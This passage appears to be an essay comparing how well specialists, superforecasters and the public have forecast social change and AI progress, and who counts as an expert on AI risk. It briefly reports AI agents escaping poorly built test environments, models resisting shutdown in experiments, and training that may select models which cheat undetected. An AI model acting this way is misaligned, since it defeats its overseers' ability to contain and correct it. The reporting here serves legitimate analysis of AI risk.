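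These forecasts were of quantities rather than yes-or-no events, so the Brier score did not apply. The organisers instead divided each team's average error by the average error from assuming that next month will be like this month, so a lower score is better. If life satisfaction moves by an average of 0.2 points a month and a team's average error is 0.3, its score is 1.5.

On average the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical average or a straight line through past data. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, came from several disciplines, used simple models and started from past data. The link between expertise and accuracy is a point in favour of specialists, though the teams that chose familiar subjects may have differed in other ways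 too.

This means a social scientist's disagreement isn't enough reason to discount a technologist's forecast about society. Psychologists may still be good judges of what social media has done, because explaining a change after comparing two groups of people takes a different skill from predicting next year's figure, which also depends on elections, pandemics and other events.

### When will machines match people?

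*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, compares specialists' and outsiders' forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. It draws on 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Most of those dates had not yet come, so Armstrong and Sotala could not score them for accuracy and instead checked whether specialists' dates differed from other people's. More than a third of all the forecasters had predicted human-level AI 16 to 25 years from the time of their forecast. Armstrong and Sotala reported that the experts were indistinguishable from the non-experts, which would suggest that AI researchers knew nothing useful about the date.

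That finding was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala later agreed. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, pointed out that the published data did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used described how each person had arrived at a date, for instance by appeal to expert authority. When AI Impacts sorted the people properly, those working specifically on human-like general intelligence gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. People may choose that work because they expect it to succeed soon, so their earlier dates don't show that they know more.

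Grace had better data from a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, which asked about 32 specific milestones. When Asterisk magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the answers in 2023, the researchers as a group seemed neither too hopeful nor too cautious. But their long-range answers depended heavily on the wording. They gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When Grace asked about the automation of every job, which means nearly the same thing, they gave an even chance within 122 years.

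### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough contest between specialists and generalists ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, asked 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. The organisers called the specialists domain experts.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers, superforecasters with superforecasters and specialists with specialists. The organisers then merged the groups so that the two kinds could argue with each other, and everybody forecast again. There were 59 questions, many with several dates. The organisers paid for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Most participants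 spent dozens of hours on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists answering in their own subject were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 SD, small enough to be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 SD below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

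Individuals in both groups were nevertheless less accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

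Almost all the forecasters underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
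| Gold medal at the mathematical olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists were clearly less surprised, but the four rows amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so anyone who didn't expect it was likely to be wrong on all of them.

The specialists also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in green technology. This optimism happened to be right for AI, but it made their green technology forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. Other enthusiasts have also expected faster progress. *Assessing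 public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 technologies that MIT Technology Review had picked as coming breakthroughs. Ten to fifteen years later, only four had passed $10 billion in sales, though that is a demanding test.

AI specialists have not always beaten generalists, even at forecasting AI. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran forecasting contests on similar tests from 2021. In the round for 2023, the forecasters underestimated progress and the AI experts underestimated it even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

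### Forecasts that nobody can mark yet

The tournament focused mainly on forecasts for 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The medians for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and, for AI, from a summary that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar.

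| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI rows show only the AI specialists, about 30 people, who were not necessarily engineers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, met nobody in his part of the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning. The specialists were also partly self-selected. Half of them dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters, and 42 per cent had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction.

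The Brier score can't settle this disagreement, which is part of a wider dispute over who counts as an expert on AI risk. The forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives to 2100, and in that case a forecast of 3 per cent will score 0.0009 and a forecast of 0.38 per cent will score 0.00001, both close to the perfect score of 0.

The organisers therefore hoped that accuracy on the 38 early questions would show whose long-range views to trust, but its correlations with estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero. People who had done well by 2025 were about as worried about 2100 as people who had done badly.

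They had also tried a substitute, paying participants to predict what the others would say. People who were good at this gave lower estimates of extinction risk, and there is some evidence that they are also more accurate over short periods. But Hadshar notes that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many of them have spent years discussing forecasts together.

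Participants argued for four months, but few changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. McCluskey blamed the format for the lack of persuasion, because the discussion was spread over too many questions to reach the real points of disagreement.

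The very small numbers may also depend on how people are asked. When the institute asked members of the public for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates of the chance of extinction fell roughly a millionfold. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities and probably less affected by the format, but nobody had tested this when the institute published the results.

### Panels and surveys in 2025 and 2026

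The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about AI every month. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 33 per cent of them by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, though on a small set of problems.

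The panel's forecasts have changed only slightly since then. In the April and May 2026 round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert forecast that AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work would arrive in 2050, and the median superforecaster forecast 2047. The panel also forecast the longest programming task that AI would be able to complete four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

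*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI researchers did better but also expected too little progress, and the heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a great open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. His comparison is looser than the tournament because the company heads' forecasts came from public remarks, not from answers to the questions the other groups were asked.

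Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped to write *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, and they later raised this to about 75 per cent. Most of the warnings in the earlier cases contained nothing that could be graded this way.

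On AI's capabilities, then, the people closest to the technology have recently forecast better than generalists. Capabilities are within their field, but the technology's effects on everyone else are a separate matter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* allows a small comparison of the two. It covers a survey of 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had worked on or studied AI, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that very advanced AI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

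| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

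They forecast the test scores fairly well, but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public worry more than threefold. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found a similar pattern in a tournament on the website Metaculus, where forecasters underestimated test scores and overestimated most other signs of progress. Hinton's forecast about radiologists also went wrong over the difference between what software can do and what happens in a hospital.

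### Forecasts of harm

Only a few of these questions concern harm to people, and hardly any require an engineer to forecast something that another discipline studies. The exceptions are recent. In the 2026 round, 68 per cent of the institute's experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, as did 67 per cent of the public but only 51 per cent of superforecasters. This forecast is very close to what Stoll said about the internet in 1995, and it has the same weakness, since the question doesn't include a way to measure meaningful relationships in 2046.

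A question about jobs is a better test. The institute asked what share of new employees at the 15 largest technology companies would have at most a year's experience. The share was 15 per cent in 2019 and had fallen to about 7 per cent by the time of the survey. The median expert expected it to stay there until 2040, while the median superforecaster expected it to recover to 10 per cent. The first of these forecasts, for 2026, can soon be scored. The scores will measure how well forecasters predicted the direction, size and timing of changes in the share, but not the cause. The fall could have causes other than AI, and some of the forecasters blamed the wider economy.

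## Who is expert on what in today's AI risk debate

Few forecasting studies ask about harm, but in 2026 the best-known people in AI were arguing about harm on the largest scale. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Within nine hours that day, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Less than three weeks later, the computer scientist Yann LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with rogue AI systems and was not worried "at all" about extinction (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio,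 who are both alarmed.

Asking who in the debate knows most about AI won't settle it, because the claim that AI may cause a catastrophe has several parts. AI has to become capable enough to do enormous damage. Either the trained systems must behave in harmful ways their makers did not intend, or people must use them to do harm. Companies and governments must also fail to prevent that harm.

| Part of the claim | Specialists | Well-known voices inside the field | Well-known voices outside it |
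|---|---|---|---|
| How fast abilities grow | AI researchers, people who test AI systems, economists who study computing | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, many company heads | Most physicists and social scientists |
| How trained systems behave | Machine-learning researchers, safety testers, security engineers | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun | Economists, most physicists |
| What people do with them | Criminologists, biologists, economists, psychologists | Economists on jobs, social scientists on persuasion | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, most company heads |
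| How companies and governments respond | Political scientists, lawyers, economists who study competition | Company heads, about their own firms | Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, physicists |

### Abilities and behaviour

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun have worked on neural networks for decades, even when most researchers preferred other methods, and they correctly predicted that the approach would succeed. But *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum essay, argues that they know less about current systems than the people building them and that, like nearly everyone else, they failed to foresee how fast recent progress would be. It advises giving their views more weight than those of most sources, but less than people would give a leading expert's views on most other subjects.

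Researchers inside the companies see new models first. Scientists often notice a model's risks months before the public can use it, Bengio said, as Dong Jing reports in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI really destroy humanity?"). He said this when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, claimed that staff there believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Early access helps researchers judge what a model can do this year, but it is much less useful for predicting what AI will do by 2030.

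Specialists think faster progress in AI would make it more dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of the chance that AI will cause a disaster killing more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if progress until 2030 is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid.

The three pioneers are also experts on how trained systems behave, and this is where they disagree most sharply. LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the recent break-ins were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the closed test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, also blamed weak containment, though he called the models the most powerful cyberweapons ever created. Bengio worries about the training itself. He argued in September that if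 companies reward models that appear to behave well, they may be selecting models that cheat without getting caught.

Both explanations could be true. A badly built test environment explains how a model reached the outside world, but not why Anthropic's models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. Wiener's bottle factory also did what its owner had asked. LeCun is no better placed than Bengio to assess the design of test environments, because that is a job for security engineers.

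Physicists have also given warnings. Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC in 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, was outside his field on all four parts. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is harder to classify because he has also done research on neural networks. He leads the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

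More than 50,000 people signed that letter within two months, but the experts among them did not necessarily expect a catastrophe. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signers and heard from 37. Most of those who replied did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi said he "disagreed with almost every line". Many had signed to get the attention of regulators or the public.

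### What people and governments will do

In his BBC interview on 10 September, Hinton said that AI could launch devastating cyberattacks or design very nasty viruses. His work on neural networks is relevant to whether a model could produce a design. Virologists and epidemiologists are the experts on whether somebody could then make the virus and how far it would spread. CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026), introduced Bengio as the most cited scientist alive, but his citations are mainly for computer science. Amodei was also outside his field when he forecast high unemployment.

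AI researchers' most common worries are also mostly about subjects outside their own field. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and another 4 per cent named the control of AI or its alignment with human values. Criminologists and media researchers know more than programmers about how people misuse a new tool.

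None of the three pioneers has special knowledge of how governments will react, though much of the danger depends on their reaction. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, soon after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not meet the terms of the survey question, because the models had already been released, but it shows that a government can act quickly.

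### Researchers disagree

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered one question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. The mean was higher because a minority gave very large figures. Grace and colleagues cautioned that the respondents were experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

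The London survey does not contradict this, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about fraud. Who is asked makes a bigger difference. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was asked nearly the same question, the median answer was about 50 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). But when a news site asked five Australian academics whether AI posed an existential risk, three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, 2025).

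Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to stop people from judging risks outside their competence. They surveyed 272 AI risk specialists three times in late 2025, showing them each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of 24 risks, participants estimated the severity of only those they said they knew about. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody takes new precautions.

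The result sounds worse than it is, because the researchers counted any loss of more than $100 billion, or more than a million deaths, as a catastrophe. They had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The participants also chose their own areas of expertise, and only a fifth of the specialists invited by email or through colleagues took part. Participants disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially from AI that pursues unintended goals, a risk with no past disasters to count.

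The team also asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, whether or not they knew the subject. Over-reliance on AI came eighth, although people who said they knew about it had rated it only twentieth for severity. Outsiders may exaggerate the risk, or they may care about things the severity scale left out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, say that such disagreement is itself alarming. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, points out that practically every scientist on the wartime atomic bomb project would have agreed that nuclear war could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that experts who cannot agree about a machine they are already building must be working in an immature field. That is a good reason not to be reassured by LeCun, but in an immature field nobody is entitled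 to much confidence, including people who are sure that everyone will die.

Hinton's figures show how little a single number can convey. He has said that his independent estimate of the risk is above 50 per cent, but that he lowers it to between 10 and 20 per cent because people he respects disagree. Ballantyne would approve of that adjustment. In September 2026 Hinton said that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within ten years was not unreasonable, and that experts were guessing at the odds (Wood 2026, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*).

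CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to explain the problem with giving a single probability. You know that one side has a star and two do not, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is therefore between one in six and four in six. Someone who gives a single figure in that range hides the fact that they haven't seen half of the die.

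### Twenty per cent against 0.12 per cent

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were specialists recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks they read, argued online and spoke by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

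The worried group and the sceptics forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI.

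Both groups thought powerful AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 per cent. They disagreed about what would follow, including how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond. Misunderstanding did not cause this disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

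Disagreements at several steps of a risk estimate can multiply into a much larger one. Suppose, with invented figures after the first step, that a worried person sees a 90 per cent chance of powerful AI, a 50 per cent chance that it then turns dangerous, and a 40 per cent chance that society fails to stop it. That person's estimate of the risk is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 18 per cent. A sceptic who agrees about the first step but puts the others at 5 and 3 per cent gets 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.03, or about 0.14 per cent. Only the middle step is about AI systems themselves, and the last is about governments and companies.

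The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group were more willing to accept such reasoning, and noted that the arrival of a cleverer species, such as humans, had often wiped out less clever ones. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450.

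Both sides named evidence that would change their minds. The sceptics wanted demonstrations, such as AI systems that seek power in harmful ways or new technologies that could kill on a vast scale. The worried group cared more about progress in alignment research. One of the best tests for both was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A clear finding would worry the sceptics, while years without one would reassure the worried group.

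Even that test would be expected to shrink a typical gap between the two sides only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. In an example from the study, a sceptic puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of an alarming result, which would raise their estimate to 3.4 per cent. Any other result would lower it to 0.4 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates average 1 per cent, as they must, because a sceptic who expected to end up higher or lower should already have changed their estimate. An alarming result can therefore more than triple a sceptic's estimate and still leave it far from the other side's.

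Some of the evidence the sceptics asked for has since arrived, including the experiments in which models interfered with their own shutdown. Superforecasters have also raised their estimates of AI's importance. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked again how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The superforecasters' average had risen from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Although superforecasters are sceptical about extinction, they gave a 70 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 per cent for the experts.

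### Past panics

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, popularised the term "technopanic" in a 2013 law journal article. He meant an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology, especially one that young people use. He argued that people usually adapt, and that governments should not restrict a technology in advance because of hypothetical harms. Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

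1. People raised alarms about earlier media, such as comic books, radio and television.
2. Those alarms turned out to be wrong.
3. The alarm about AI is like them, so we should discount it.

The first premise is true, but the second is only partly true. Television did not stunt American children's minds, but people voted less where it arrived. Selection bias also makes the alarms look less accurate than they were, because people rarely call an alarm a "panic" if it came true.

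The psychologist Amy Orben described the same recurring pattern in 2020 but drew a different lesson. She argued that researchers start from scratch each time a new technology appears, and reliable answers come too late to guide policy. Her argument does not show that the fears were baseless.

The third premise is the weakest. Builders of earlier technologies, such as de Forest and Wiener, also gave warnings, so the alarm among AI's inventors is less unusual than it seems. But most media panics concerned how children spent their time, and society could watch what happened and adjust, which would be impossible after an extinction. Every past warning of extinction was bound to look false in hindsight, because a correct one would have left nobody to look back. The historical record is better evidence against warnings of smaller disasters, which would have left survivors.

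In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) write that using the past to justify scepticism about AI "stands on shaky ground". They are not neutral judges, since they set out to sort the sceptics' arguments by the type of mistake involved. If AI is unlike anything before it, people worried about AI can't rely on history either.

### Ignored warnings

The opposite argument is that people in charge have ignored experts' warnings before, with disastrous results, so we should listen this time. The philosopher Huw Price gives an example in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). In January 1986 Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets, argued for hours against launching because they feared the cold would make the boosters' rubber seals fail. After pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. The seals failed the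 next day and all seven crew died.

This argument depends on selection bias as much as the first one does. People remember Boisjoly because he was right, and forget any warnings that came before uneventful launches. But we can check one forecast about the shuttle. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

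The comparison with AI is also limited. Boisjoly's team had designed the part, had seen damage to it on earlier flights, and could say which condition would make it fail and when. Price acknowledges that the link between AI experts and the danger is less direct, because the machines they fear do not exist yet. Boisjoly was also speaking entirely within his field, whereas warnings about AI involve viruses, markets and governments as well as engineering.

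### A lower bar for raising an alarm

Price's main argument, which does not depend on history, is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals admit many people who turn out not to be having heart attacks, because sending one real case home is much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free, because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. When the possible harm is the end of humanity, people who raise the alarm need only show that the risk is not negligible, while people who dismiss it must show that it is negligible.

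The larger the possible loss, the smaller the chance of disaster needed to justify a precaution. A precaution is worth its cost *C* if the chance of disaster *p* multiplied by the loss *L* is greater than *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. If a hypothetical precaution costs £1 billion and fully prevents a loss of £100 billion, it is worthwhile when the chance is above 1 per cent. If the loss would be £100 trillion, it is worthwhile when the chance is above 1 in 100,000. Evidence that the chance is below 1 per cent would therefore be enough to reject the precaution in the first case but not in the second.

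The obvious objection is that this would justify any alarm and prevent every shuttle launch. Philosophers call the extreme version "Pascal's mugging". A stranger threatens to cause an enormous disaster unless you hand over your wallet. However little you believe the threat, the stranger can always name a worse one, until the tiny probability multiplied by the enormous harm outweighs the loss of the wallet.

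Price replies that we should consider the expertise of the person raising the alarm, and that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. He suggests the risk of a commercial flight, about one serious accident in 10 million, as a rough upper limit on what is acceptable. Even the sceptics' median estimate, 0.12 per cent, is about 12,000 times higher. One sceptic told the Forecasting Research Institute that a 1 per cent risk was high. However, people are poor at estimating very small probabilities, so his reply is only as reliable as the estimates.

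A better objection is that precautions can be dangerous too. Someone who says that a pause would let a dictatorship build the most powerful AI first is also warning of a catastrophe, and by Price's rule that warning deserves the same low bar. The rule therefore gives us a reason to investigate both dangers, but it doesn't settle whether to pause.

### Interests

In 2023 the journal *Nature* said in an editorial that talk of all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investors and weakening the case for regulation. LeCun thinks the opposite, and told Forlini that warnings from Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Either could be right, since a frightening product may attract investors but repel voters. A coordinated slowdown could also protect the companies already ahead, and the industry was divided over it within days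 (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

The people playing down the danger have interests too. LeCun has his own AI company, AMI Labs, which would have to obey any strict rules. Gomez wants companies other than the giants to help write those rules, and he runs a smaller AI company himself.

Academics and charities need money and attention as well. Bengio founded a non-profit laboratory, LawZero, with money from donors concerned about AI safety. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell and an institute that depends on donations. Price was academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Aaron Snoswell, one of the five academics, disclosed that OpenAI had funded one of his team's projects. Hinton seems to have less at stake financially, since he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, but he has a reputation to protect.

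Many of the people warning about AI risk are probably sincere. Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that some staff at leading laboratories and at Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. That makes it hard to dismiss all the warnings as advertising. But sincere people can be wrong, and people who think AI is the most important thing in the world are especially likely to apply for these jobs.

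When company heads warn about their own products, it is more informative to look at what they give up by doing so. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily held back its Mythos model because of its capabilities, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel took this as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level. A company gives up more by holding back a product than by giving an interview, though customers also learn from it how powerful the product is. The agreement of 12 September would be a stronger signal if the companies delayed models at the risk of losing sales to rivals. ABC News's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported within days that putting the agreement into practice was harder than reaching it.
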